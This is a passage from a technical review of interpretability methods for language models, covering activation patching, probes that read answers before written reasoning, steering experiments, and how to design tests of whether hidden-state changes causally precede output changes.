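A patch can put the model in a state that no ordinary text would produce. Grant and colleagues found that three common intervention methods all moved hidden states away from their natural distribution. They also cite experiments that multiplied a feature's value by up to 15.

They use a small network to show how this can produce a false confirmation. The network sorts states into class A and class B, and one of its units stays at zero for every natural state. A researcher who adds the average difference between A and B to a class B state gets the expected answer, A. In one of the two cases they work through, the entire score for A comes from that unit. When they move the patched state to the nearest point within class A's natural range, the network no longer answers A.

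Patching only part of a state can also change the output through a component that plays no part in the model's normal behaviour, as Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023. Suppose a state has two coordinates. The first is +1 or −1 depending on the input but has no effect on the output. The second can affect the output but is 0 for every normal input. If a researcher copies only the component along the diagonal (1, 1) from the state (1, 0) into the state (−1, 0), the result is (0, 1). The second coordinate is now active and changes the output. Copying the whole state would have given (1, 0) and left the output unchanged.

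A whole state copied from a real run is natural by itself, but its combination with another run's text may not be. In the sea example, the model would never normally have a "rough" state at the comma after "calm". Grant and colleagues argue that whether such a mismatch matters depends on the claim. If the mismatch lies in directions that the later layers don't use, it can't affect conclusions about what those layers compute as a whole.

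Some mismatches have a large effect in some contexts and none in others. In another of Grant and colleagues' examples, a patched network still outputs A, but switches to C after a change in context that would normally be too small to matter. They therefore recommend reporting how far patched states lie from natural ones and repeating the patch in different contexts.

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) provides software that does the first of these for reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The software measures how far a patched state is from natural states, adjusting for how much natural states usually vary in each direction, and flags patches that lie far outside the natural range. A check on one state at a time could still miss a state that is natural in itself but doesn't fit the text it is patched into.

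Grant and colleagues also trained their patching method to keep patched states close to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced the mismatch between the two without making the patches less accurate. They caution that a smaller mismatch lowers the risk of activating an unnatural pathway but doesn't remove it.

### Backup routes

A patch can also have no effect because another part of the model supplies the same information. Suppose the margins in the sea example were +2.0 with neither change, +2.0 with only the state changed, +2.0 with only the text changed, and −1.5 with both. Either the original state or the original text would then be enough to keep "sail" ahead. The state-only and token-only effects would both be zero, and the interaction would be −3.5. A researcher who ran only the state patch would wrongly conclude that the state was irrelevant.

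Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, looked for redundancy in a 781-million-parameter model that keeps four parallel hidden states, or streams, at each position. They set two streams to zero, measured the KL divergence from the intact model's output, and then restored one of the two. With streams 0 and 2 set to zero, restoring stream 0 alone removed 81% of the divergence on average, and restoring stream 2 alone removed 75%, which they interpret as redundancy.

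These percentages are weaker evidence of redundancy than they look. Small KL divergences grow with the square of the difference, so two streams that each supplied half of the same effect, with no redundancy, would also give about 75%. Removing each stream alone would be a clearer test. If either is a backup for the other, removing one should do little damage and removing both should do a lot.

Backups may also explain why a component's direct contribution to the output is a poor guide to the effect of changing it. In two reward models, Nadaf compared each component's direct contribution to the score with the effect of patching it. The average rank correlations were −0.26 and −0.03. Nadaf suggests that other pathways compensate for the patched component.

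### Controls for the patch itself

Any large enough disturbance might change a model's output, so a patch needs a control that disturbs the model without carrying the relevant information. In *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), the main patch replaces the hidden state at a repeated name with the state from a matching prompt that has a different name in that position. The control replaces it with a random vector of the same length, using a new one for every prompt and layer. If both changed the output equally, the effect would come from losing the original state, not from the new name.

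A random vector of the right length can still be unlike any natural hidden state, and may disrupt the model more than a real one would. Gao and Gao added a gentler control, replacing an example sentence with another of the same class and length. This moved the margin by only 0.08 nats, and patches from that prompt moved it by at most 0.06. The large effects in their main experiment therefore came from the sentence's class rather than its wording. They also confirmed every set of attention heads on fresh prompts, which guards against selecting sets that scored highest by chance in a large search.

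Sometimes the experiment adds tokens, and their effect needs its own control. *StateSwap* (2026) inserted an extra token into multiple-choice questions and swapped its hidden state between prompts asking the model to support options and prompts asking it to eliminate them. The swap changed the answers in both models tested. Controls that only inserted the token, or made unstructured changes to its hidden state, helped separate the effect of the swapped state from that of the added token.

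The simplest control copies a state from a run back into the same run. The output should stay exactly the same, and any change points to a software fault. Rana did a version of this check by running the patching code without replacing anything, and it reproduced the original probabilities exactly. But when Rana evaluated the same prompts in different batches, the probability of the next token shifted by a median of 0.003 and by as much as 0.18. A patched run and the run it is compared with therefore need the same batch arrangement, or rounding differences could be mistaken for an effect of the patch.

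## Does an answer readable before it is written show that the model has already decided?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers often find that a probe can read the answer from the hidden states well before the written reasoning reaches it, and they conclude that the model had already decided. This is the most common form of the claim that hidden states change before the text does.

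In one sense, the prompt and the weights already decide every answer under greedy decoding. A more useful definition is that the model has decided once its answer no longer depends on the reasoning still to come, so it would give the same answer after different reasoning. A probe doesn't test this, because it might be detecting features of the question that predict the answer, which is the common-cause problem again, or the word that the model is about to write.

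### Reading later tokens from one state

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of how much about later tokens can be predicted from one hidden state. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", the 28-layer model GPT-J-6B continues with "New" and then "York". The state at "in" has to produce "New", and the paper tested whether it also contains information about "York".

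A linear map from that state to the model's final state one position later gave the right second token in 29.2% of cases at the best layer. Pal and colleagues also copied the state into an unrelated prompt, which they had optimised to draw out such information, and let the model continue. This gave the right token in 48.4% of cases, more than twice the accuracy of a baseline that predicts each token from the one before it.

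For the third and fourth tokens, the linear map's accuracy fell to 19.0% and 15.8%, while the copying method stayed at 43.7% and 46.9%. But the copying method also received the tokens in between, so it already had "New" when it predicted "York". The linear map had only the one state, so its figures are a better guide to how quickly the information fades with distance. However, a linear map can miss information stored in a more complicated form.

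Later studies found that how far ahead hidden states carry information about the output depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models trained on text from a formal grammar computed little in advance beyond the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths through a graph held information about much later ones. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) had two models generate random samples. Hidden states predicted near tokens much better than distant ones, but the predictions improved as the models generated more text. By the end, hidden states explained nearly 80% of the variance in future tokens for a Llama model and almost all of it for a Qwen model. The text already generated may itself have made the rest easier to predict.

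A model sometimes needs to look ahead to choose the current token. For example, the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next word. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) trained a version of the Future Lens probe on the states where models choose the article. In late layers, the probe's top five guesses included the word after the article up to about 90% of the time, far more often than for comparable random tokens. But that word is only one past the article, whereas claims about early decisions involve answers that may be hundreds of tokens away.

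### Answers readable before the reasoning starts

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied a model's choice between calling a tool, such as a weather service, and replying without one. They tested Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. A linear probe on the hidden state just before the first reasoning token predicted the choice with an AUC above 90% in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 95% in three. AUC is the chance that the probe ranks a random tool-calling case above a random case without a call, so guessing gives 50%.

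Probes at later positions did worse at first, with a dip about 5% of the way through the reasoning, but came close to 100% by its end. The probe before the reasoning agreed with the one at the end more than 80% of the time. The dip has no obvious explanation if the model had already made its final decision before the reasoning began.

The choice may also be largely predictable from the prompt. Some When2Call prompts offer no tools at all. For BFCL, Esakkiraja and colleagues combined a set of requests that no available tool fits with a set of simple requests that a tool can handle. A probe could score well by detecting the kind of request, even if the model had not settled on an action.

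Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found similar results for two-option questions. They tested three Qwen 2.5 models and two Gemma 2 models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four tasks: spotting anachronisms, judging whether an action is socially acceptable, judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and checking a conclusion about the order of objects. The probe read the last token of the prompt, the colon in "Let's think step by step:".

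They also tested how much the answers depended on the written reasoning. For 50 correct answers per model and task, they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis or with similar reasoning that contained a mistake and implied the opposite answer. The ranges below cover the five models.

| Task | Probe AUC before the reasoning | Answers changed by removing the reasoning | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
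|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social judgements | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports sentences | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

On anachronisms, the probe predicted the answer almost perfectly before the reasoning started, yet misleading reasoning changed most of the answers. So the model had not already decided, if deciding means that later text can no longer change the answer. Cox and colleagues describe these answers as formed before the reasoning but open to being overridden.

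A weak probe doesn't show that an answer is unavailable to the model, either. On logical deduction, the probe for Qwen 2.5 3B scored only 0.690, but removing the reasoning changed none of the 50 answers. The model could evidently reach those answers without the written steps, even though a linear probe predicted them poorly from a single hidden state.

The answer read out early can also differ from the one the model gives. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but the model usually recommended walking. Jo read the hidden states with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states. Just before the recommendation appeared, the oracle output "walk" in 10 of 16 runs that recommended walking and in 5 of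 6 runs that recommended driving. On unrelated text, it output "walk" 17% of the time.

Six runs is a very small sample, and the oracle's answers depended on how the question was worded. When Jo tested it on positions that included the recommendation itself, it identified "walk" in 11 of 16 cases when the question offered the two options, but in only 2 of 16 when the question was open-ended. Still, the five runs show how a readout can reflect a general leaning towards one answer while the run ends with the other.

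### Reading the next word instead of the answer

When a model compares several candidate answers in its output, it names them one after another. Just before it writes a name, its hidden state must contain the information that produces that name. A probe for the final answer might therefore succeed at that point just because the next word happens to be the answer.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated these possibilities by training two probes of the same kind at the same positions, one to predict the candidate about to appear and the other to predict the final answer. They used DecisionDepth, a set of synthetic puzzles with several candidate answers, and kept only the runs that ended in the right answer. In each run, they took the hidden state at the token before the model first named a wrong candidate, provided it hadn't yet named the right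 one.

In Qwen3.5-4B, the probes identified the next candidate in 96.6% of 353 cases and the final answer in 22.1%. Guessing would give 18.6% for the final answer. For the next candidate, the baseline is 23.4%, because that candidate is always a wrong one and so there is one fewer to choose from. The emission gap compares the two accuracies after subtracting these baselines:

Emission gap = [Acc(*M*) − mean of 1/(*K* − 1)] − [Acc(*F*) − mean of 1/*K*]

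*M* is the candidate named next, *F* is the final answer, and *K* is the number of candidates in a puzzle. The rounded figures give a gap of (0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186) = 0.697, and Han and colleagues report 0.696. A gap near zero would mean that both targets were equally readable relative to guessing. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 0.575.

The probe's accuracy in reading the final answer also rose just before the answer appeared and fell soon after. In Qwen3.5-4B, accuracy was 18.2% sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, 39.3% four tokens before and 85.7% one token before. Two tokens after the answer appeared, it had fallen to 38.9%.

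A probe this small might have missed an answer present in the hidden states. To check, Han and colleagues added the right answer's embedding to the hidden states at different strengths and retrained the probe. Adding it at a tenth of full strength raised accuracy from 22.1% to 31.7%. The probe could detect a fairly faint signal of this kind, but the model might encode its answer in some other form.

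### The opposite result

Han and colleagues then found the reverse in Qwen3-8B. This time the model used its thinking mode to reason about multiple-choice knowledge questions from the MMLU benchmark, and the probe could use all the hidden states up to the current position. The researchers tested positions where the next option letter the model mentioned differed from its final answer.

The probe could read both targets, but it read the final answer better. Across 467 questions, it beat a baseline of always guessing the most common letter by 62.8 percentage points for the final answer and by 23.0 for the next letter. Even before the model had mentioned any option, the probe beat the baseline by 40.2 points for the final answer. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe named the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5% of the time, so it was not just reading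 which option was correct.

The model, the task, the positions and the probe had all changed, so the cause of the reversal is unclear. Han and colleagues tried to test each of two models on each of two tasks, but the probes for the next candidate failed to train reliably on DecisionDepth. In an exploratory run, Qwen3.5-4B also favoured the final answer on MMLU, by 35.6 points at one layer. The same model had favoured the next candidate on DecisionDepth, so a difference between models probably does not fully explain the reversal.

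The tasks may matter more, because a model can often answer a knowledge question without working through it, while DecisionDepth's puzzles seem to require step-by-step reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B scored 51.1% on them when it wrote out its reasoning, but only 17.8%, no better than guessing, when it had to answer directly. There may have been no answer for a probe to find at the start. Cox and colleagues' probes scored lowest on logical deduction, which fits the same pattern.

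### Answers that form during the reasoning

Arithmetic problems let researchers time each step. In *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) gave models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?" and trained a separate probe for each variable at every layer and token position. In Qwen2.5-7B, probes on the problem's tokens predicted B, which takes one step, with 99.7% accuracy and A, which takes two, with 54.7%. The second figure is far better than guessing a digit, but below the 90% that Kudo and colleagues required before counting a value as worked out.

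The accuracy of reading A's value from the hidden state passed 90% only after the model had written "B = 5" and was writing "A = 1 + B" again. The model had not yet written "A = 1 + 5" or "A = 6", so the hidden state contained the answer before the text did. In a problem where finding A took three steps, accuracy before the written solution was 25.1%. Other models showed a similar pattern.

Some problems also included a variable that wasn't needed for the answer. Probes read its value with 99.1% accuracy before the written solution began. The model had worked out the value anyway, so a readable value is not necessarily one that the model will use.

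Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, found a decision that became readable only at the end of the reasoning. They gave Qwen3-8B part of a group conversation and had it decide whether to speak. Before the reasoning began, a probe of the hidden state predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.664. A simple classifier that read only the words of the conversation scored 0.631, so the hidden state added little. The probe still scored between 0.64 and 0.68 at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the reasoning, then 0.976 at the end.

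The model may have formed its decision late, but the probe at the end could also have read it from reasoning that already stated the conclusion. With no measurements between 75% and the end, the data can't show whether the decision or the written conclusion came first. These results came from short conversations that Mendi and Bent reconstructed to control for differences in wording. On full conversations, there was a modest signal before the reasoning beyond what the text-only classifier could find.

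Mendi and Bent trained a version of the model to answer without reasoning, and it gave the opposite result. A probe on the last position of its prompt scored 0.997, compared with 0.621 for a text-only classifier. They take this as a sign that the model commits immediately. But the next token is the decision itself, so a high score is expected there, as it is just before a named candidate in DecisionDepth.

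An answer can also settle partway through the reasoning. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut reasoning off after each sentence and made the model answer from there. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, and the final answer was stable after that. This happened 13% to 23% of the way through the reasoning in a Gemma 4 model and 43% to 68% of the way through in gpt-oss-20b, depending on the task. They excluded questions the model got right without reasoning, so these figures don't cover cases where an answer was available from the start.

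They call the reasoning after that sentence epiphenomenal, meaning it has no effect on the answer. To test this in gpt-oss-20b, they altered numbers in its solutions to competition maths problems. The answer stayed the same in 95% of runs when they altered 20% of the numbers after the jump, and in 61% when they altered 20% of the numbers up to the jump and removed the rest.

The later text clearly mattered less, but altering half of its numbers still changed the answer in 28% of runs, even though the earlier reasoning was intact. The comparison was also uneven, because a model with altered early reasoning had no later text in which to correct the errors.

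### What steering adds

Steering, unlike probing, can show that a direction in the hidden states affects the answer. Esakkiraja and colleagues subtracted the average pre-reasoning state of cases without a tool call from the average state of cases with one. They added this vector to the hidden states to induce tool calls and subtracted it to suppress them. At the highest strength they tried, steering changed the following shares of 100 test cases per direction.

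| Model and benchmark | Tool calls suppressed | Tool calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

In a control test, steering with a vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions. The effect therefore depends on the vector's direction as well as its size.

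Steering also tended to lengthen the reasoning. Dividing the cases by model, benchmark, direction and whether the decision flipped gives 16 groups, and average length increased in 13 of them, by as much as 2.3 times. For every combination of model, benchmark and direction, the cases that flipped had longer reasoning on average before steering than the cases that resisted. For example, among the cases where steering was used to suppress Qwen's tool calls on When2Call, those that flipped had averaged 537 tokens before steering and those that resisted had averaged 208. Steering may therefore have worked mainly on cases where the model was already less sure.

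Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, found more direct evidence of this in Llama-3.2 3B. At each token of a written answer, they substituted likely alternatives, sampled many continuations and recorded the final answer each one reached. From these they estimated the probability of each final answer at every point in the text.

In one problem about profit and loss, the correct answer was a 3% profit. At token 114, the model wrote "loss", and the probabilities shifted sharply towards a 3% loss. Steering towards the correct answer worked fairly well before that token and almost never afterwards. Over the whole text, steering success and the probability of the correct answer without steering had a correlation of 0.57 on logarithmic scales. In this example, the model became committed to an answer when it sampled a particular token.

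Zur and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the probabilities of Llama's final answers. The error, measured as KL divergence, was 0.11 using Llama's own hidden states and 0.19 using those of Gemma-2 2B as it read the same text. Zur and colleagues suggest that Llama's states may carry information about its future that the text does not. But the text determines Llama's states, so the gap shows only that a linear probe could use them more easily than the states of another, smaller model.

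Cox and colleagues steered along their probe direction too. They plot the share of answers that changed at each steering strength, and Jo summarizes the result as answers flipping "in over half of cases". As a control, they steered with a random vector of the same length at right angles to the probe direction. The probe direction changed more answers than the control in every model and task, with the largest differences in Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

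The control matters because these questions have two options, so a model that steering had reduced to guessing would change about half its answers. The share of answers changed by the control often levelled off near 50%. In a separate test on the reasoning model gpt-oss-20b, steering along the probe direction changed barely more answers than the control did, even on anachronisms, where the probe scored above 0.9.

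Han and colleagues tried to steer the model, but their method failed a basic check. They pushed the hidden state at the point where the model writes its final answer towards a different candidate, which should change the answer if the method works at all. None of the 400 answers changed, so they drew no conclusion from the experiment.

They then copied whole hidden states between positions in the same run. When the copied state came from just before another candidate's name, the model named that candidate next in 70.0% of cases, compared with 8.6% when it came from a random position. The final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without any copying. This suggests that the state before a candidate's name controls the name much more than it controls the final answer. But the experiment was exploratory, and a state from just before a name must contain the information that produces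 that name.

### Can change the answer, or normally does?

A direction that can change an answer need not be the one that normally produces it. The large pushes used in two studies are one reason for doubt. In the formulas used by Esakkiraja and colleagues and by Cox and colleagues, a strength of 1 moves a hidden state by the full average difference between the two classes. If the direction alone normally determined the decision, a push of about that size should change many decisions. Esakkiraja and colleagues used strengths from 4 to 30, and strength 4 changed only 3% to 16% of decisions in thinking mode. Cox and colleagues tried strengths of up to 20. These comparisons assume that neither group rescaled its vectors before adding them.

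Both groups also kept steering while the model wrote, including at the tokens that gave the final answer or action. Part of the effect could come from pushing the model towards a particular answer token, which would be little evidence that the model had decided before reasoning. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it to future work to test what happens when steering stops before the answer.

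In some steered runs, the answer changed without the reasoning changing to match. The model wrote true premises and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. In one run, it wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest. The early answer may have bypassed the reasoning, but steering at the answer token would have the same result.

In other runs, the model produced a false premise that supported the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Cox and colleagues argue that a model whose reasoning had simply broken down wouldn't produce such a well-chosen falsehood. But this argument applies to only 23.5% of a random sample of 200 steered runs that a judge model classified. Another 20% had true premises and a conclusion that didn't follow. In 54%, a premise was false and the conclusion didn't follow either, which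 is closer to what general damage would produce.

### Through the text or around it

A steered model may also reach its new answer through the text it writes. In one of Esakkiraja and colleagues' examples, a user asks Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. Without steering, the model explains that it can't play music. With steering, it reasons that the user must want the volume tool, and sets the volume to 100. The argument is poor, but the tool call follows from it. On When2Call, steering at the highest strength induced tool calls in 62% of cases when Qwen reasoned first and 29% when it didn't. This is consistent with an effect that builds up through the text, although a longer text also gives the vector more tokens to act on.

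Kudo and colleagues tested the two routes directly. In Qwen2.5-7B, they took hidden states at two positions in a problem where B was 2 + 3 and copied them into a problem where B was 2 + 4. In all 2,000 test cases, the model then wrote a solution that ended with the first problem's answer. Copying states from positions where the probes couldn't read B had no effect.

They then repeated the patch but kept the original written solution, with B equal to 6, in place before the answer. This time the patch changed none of the 2,000 answers. The early states had affected the answer only by changing what the model wrote, so they causally preceded the answer even though the model had not decided it in advance.

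The copied positions appear to include the digit that differed between the problems, so the model could have picked up the new digit and redone the sum rather than receiving the value of B directly from the patch. Arithmetic also makes it easier for the model to work from the text, since the written steps contain everything needed for the answer. In Cox and colleagues' social judgements, removing the reasoning changed at most 2% of answers, so the model could clearly reach most of them without it.

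## How should a test of causal precedence be designed?

A test of whether the hidden state changes before the output token does is informative only if the token could have changed first. Even then, showing that one change caused the other requires an intervention.

Suppose a researcher runs a model twice on each of several hundred maths questions, using greedy decoding. In the second run, the researcher adds a small vector to the layer-10 hidden state at position 5. The researcher claims that this changes the layer-20 hidden states a few positions later, and that those changes cause errors in the text.

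The test tracks two events from position 6 onwards. A state event is a position where the two runs' layer-20 states differ by more than a set threshold. A flip is the first position where their output tokens differ. Either event can come first. The push might keep the layer-20 difference above the threshold for ten positions before any token changes, or it might change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen at position 6 while the difference is still below the threshold.

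### State the hypothesis and the source of the difference

The hypothesis should specify the layer, the measure and the result that would count against it. "A hidden state changed before the text did" is too weak, because two greedy runs can't choose different tokens unless their final hidden states or their unembedding arithmetic differ. A stronger hypothesis is that removing the layer-20 shift would prevent the change in output token, which would be false if the token still changed after the shift was removed.

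If possible, the test should also introduce the difference between the runs at one known position. If the runs differ in batch size or in the number of passes per token, a new difference enters at every position, so removing one state change would leave the others in place.

### Measure the noise floor

The researcher first repeats the unmodified run exactly, which Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) call an identity control in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*. This control produced no flips in any of their valid runs. It checks for randomness in the software but doesn't measure the rounding differences that appear when the batch changes.

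Special software can remove those differences. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes sending Qwen3-235B the same prompt about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different answers. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The answers differed because the server's load had changed the batch size, which changed the order of additions. With routines that keep that order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, those routines took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

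A researcher who can't fix the batch should therefore measure the noise floor at the batch sizes and text lengths that the test will use, because rounding noise can vary with both. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that in a small Qwen model with 384-token sequences, moving from a batch of one to a batch of 8 or 16 changed the margin at about 54% of steps, while moving to a batch of 32 changed it at none. With 512 tokens, no batch size they tried made any difference, so someone who measured only at that length would wrongly conclude that the model had no rounding noise.

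Higher numerical precision lowers the noise floor. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) changed the batch size for three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. In BF16, this typically moved the hidden states at the end of the prompt by 0.5% to 1.3% of their length. In FP16, they moved about one-eighth as far, and in FP32 they moved by less than a millionth of their length or not at all. Yuan and colleagues report that FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time. Their LayerCast method stores the weights in 16 bits but computes in 32, which uses 34% less memory than FP32 and kept the share of diverging answers below 3.4%.

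### Set the threshold on separate questions

The researcher should choose the threshold using questions that the main test leaves out. Aviss fitted SST V2's threshold to the same 198 questions that tested the order. A reasonable threshold is the hidden-state difference that rounding error exceeds at only 0.1% of positions. If the errors were independent, about 10% of runs would still have a false state event within 100 positions.

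The choice of measure can also bias the test toward one order of events. Khatri counted a pair of runs as processing different tokens when the relative distance between their hidden states at layer 3 was above 0.1. The share of diverged runs found this way differed from the share found by comparing the tokens themselves by about one percentage point on average. The method works because hidden states at such an early layer mostly reflect the token the model has just read. For the same reason, crossing this threshold would be a bad choice of state event, since it would nearly always register a change just after a flip.

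A state event defined by a probe needs two more checks. First, a second probe should be trained to predict the next token, as Han and colleagues did, to show that the original probe isn't just detecting the upcoming word. Second, the probe should be compared with one trained on an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, predicted the sentiment of film reviews far better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on copies of BERT with random weights. Much of what a probe detects may therefore already be present in the words.

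### Record when each event happens

The count should start after any position where a state event is certain. In the example, it starts at position 6 because the push makes a difference at position 5 almost certain. SST V2 found zero exceptions because it counted such a position.

The researcher then follows each question until the flip or the end of the recording. If both events happen at the same position, the result is a tie.

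Runs that reach the end of the recording without a flip are called censored, because the flip may happen later. If a state event has already occurred in a censored run, it came before any flip, but by an unknown amount. If neither event has occurred, their order is unknown. Censored runs still count towards the flip rate at each position, which is the number of flips there divided by the number of runs that had not flipped earlier. Chu and colleagues calculated their flip rates this way.

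An order test also needs to record every token position. Khatri recorded only the 1st, 5th, 10th and 20th generated tokens. If two runs match at token 5 and differ at token 10, they probably diverged somewhere from token 6 to token 10, but the data don't show where. They might instead have diverged before token 5 and happened to match there.

### Work out what chance would produce

Suppose state events and flips have nothing to do with each other. At each position, a state event occurs with probability *q* and a flip with probability *h*, independently. The chance that neither occurs at a given position is (1 − *h*)(1 − *q*). For the flip to come strictly first at the *n*th position, neither event can have occurred at the previous *n* − 1 positions, and then the flip must occur without a state event:

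[(1 − *h*)(1 − *q*)]ⁿ⁻¹ × *h*(1 − *q*)

Adding this up over all positions gives:

P(flip first) = *h*(1 − *q*) / [1 − (1 − *h*)(1 − *q*)]

With *q* = 0.2 and *h* = 0.05, this is 0.04 / 0.24, or 16.7%. The chance of a tie is 0.01 / 0.24, or 4.2%, and the chance that the state event comes first is 0.19 / 0.24, or 79.2%. So the state would change first in about four runs out of five even without a causal link.

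In the next table, *h* stays at 0.05 and *q* varies. The values 0.04 and 0.42 are the lowest and highest rates that Aviss found after position 0.

| *q* | Flip first | Tie | State event first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 54.5% | 2.3% | 43.2% |
| 0.20 | 16.7% | 4.2% | 79.2% |
| 0.42 | 6.5% | 4.7% | 88.9% |
| 1.00 | 0% | 5.0% | 95.0% |

A researcher can make the state event come first more often just by lowering the threshold, because counting smaller changes raises *q*. When *q* is 1 at the first position, the flip can never come first.

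In the same model, discarding censored runs understates how often the state event comes first. With *q* = 0.2, *h* = 0.05 and a recording of ten positions, 60% of runs have no flip. The state event comes first in only 51% of the remaining runs, compared with 79% when the recording has no limit. Early flips are more likely to fall inside the recording, and they leave less time for a state event to come before them.

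### Shuffle the events between questions

Real rates vary from position to position, so a single *q* and *h* are only a rough guide. Shuffling the data gives a null that keeps these rates. At each position, the researcher randomly reassigns the state events among all the questions that haven't yet flipped. This preserves the flips and the number of state events at each position, and breaks only the link between a question's state events and its own flip.

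A small example has four questions:

| Question | State event | Flip |
|---|---|---|
| A | Position 6 | Position 7 |
| B | Position 6 | Position 7 |
| C | None | None |
| D | None | None |

Both flips follow a state event. But there are six ways to assign two state events at position 6 to four questions, and one of them assigns the events to A and B, so chance would produce this result one time in six. If all four questions had a state event at position 6, every shuffle would give the same result as the real data, and the *p*-value would be 1. The shuffle can therefore show when the design guarantees the order.

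With more questions, the researcher draws a random sample of *B* shuffles. If *k* of them give at least as many flips preceded by a state event as the real data, then, by the formula in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*:

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1)

The smallest possible *p*-value is about 0.048 with 20 shuffles and 0.001 with 999. If several pairs of runs come from the same question, the shuffle should move them as a group.

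A result stronger than the one from shuffled data could still come from a common cause. Some questions have many near-ties, and their runs may both flip early and have unusual hidden states. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found 62 flips in 32,640 steps of one small model, all at steps where the margin was below 0.05. Such steps made up only 4.3% of the total. Shuffling only among questions with similar margins removes much of this problem.

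### Allow for measurement error and for the margins

Rounding can also change a probe's reading, which can create or hide a state event. Khatri trained 768 probes to detect spam text messages or to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then checked how often a probe's classification changed between two runs that differed only in batch size, number format or, for some pairs, GPU.

| What the probe read | Verdicts that changed |
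|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 0.076% |
| Generated text, where the recorded tokens matched | 0.12–0.15% |
| 20th generated token, where the texts had diverged | 12.9% |

Rounding alone therefore rarely changes a verdict. Some of the changes in the middle row may come from divergences between the recorded positions. Both tasks were fairly easy for the probes, and Khatri expects probes for harder distinctions to be less stable.

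A probe's accuracy does not reflect most of these changes, because new errors and new correct answers cancel out. At the 20th token, 2.76% of all verdicts changed, but accuracy typically moved by only 0.31 percentage points. An order test should therefore compare verdicts question by question.

When Khatri changed only the batch size in BF16, 2.1% of the tokens that the models produced at the end of the prompt changed, compared with 0.14% of the probe verdicts there. If those rates held at every position and the two events were unrelated, then by the formula above the token would change first in 94% of runs. A researcher who saw tokens change before probe verdicts under rounding would therefore learn little about causation.

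Training can change the flip rate too. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty fine-tuned a Qwen model with about half a billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and added a penalty for small margins to the usual training loss:

penalty = max(0, *m* − margin)

They set *m* to twice the 99.9th percentile of the measured rounding noise, so that nearly all rounding differences would be too small to reverse a margin above *m*. With the penalty, 38.1% of answers differed between a batch of one and a batch of 32, compared with 53.8% for the same fine-tuning without it. The number of flips fell from 197 to 128, but accuracy also fell, from 35.94% to 33.06%.

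The penalty made narrow margins rarer but didn't reduce the rounding noise. The remaining flips had the same median margin as before, 0.125. The training also helped only on text like the training data, and the experiments didn't include larger models.

In the null model, cutting *h* by the same 35%, from 0.05 to 0.0325, lowers the share of runs in which the flip comes first from 16.7% to 11.5%. So widening the model's margins can change the observed order even if the state event has no more influence on the tokens than before.

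### Remove the state change

If the temporal order of the state event and the flip beats the null, that supports predictive precedence at most, so the researcher next removes the state event to test whether it causes the flip. This test is simpler than the two-by-two design for runs with different texts, because the runs with and without the state event have the same tokens up to the flip.

Suppose the hidden state changes at position 9 and the output token changes at position 14. The researcher reruns the pushed version, teacher-forces the shared tokens up to position 13, and, while the K/V cache is filling, replaces the layer-20 state at position 9 with the one from the unpushed run. If the original token returns at position 14, the token change depended on the state at position 9.

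The patch must not cover so much that it restores the original token by construction, as replacing the layer-20 states at every position from 5 to 14 would. Nor should it replace the token along with the state, because the test then couldn't isolate the state's effect. Chu and colleagues made batched runs match their reference texts completely by repairing the K/V cache at each flip, with an average of 0.93 to 2.35 repairs per answer. But the texts could match only if the tokens at those flips were corrected too, so the result doesn't separate the effect of repairing the cache from the effect of correcting the tokens.

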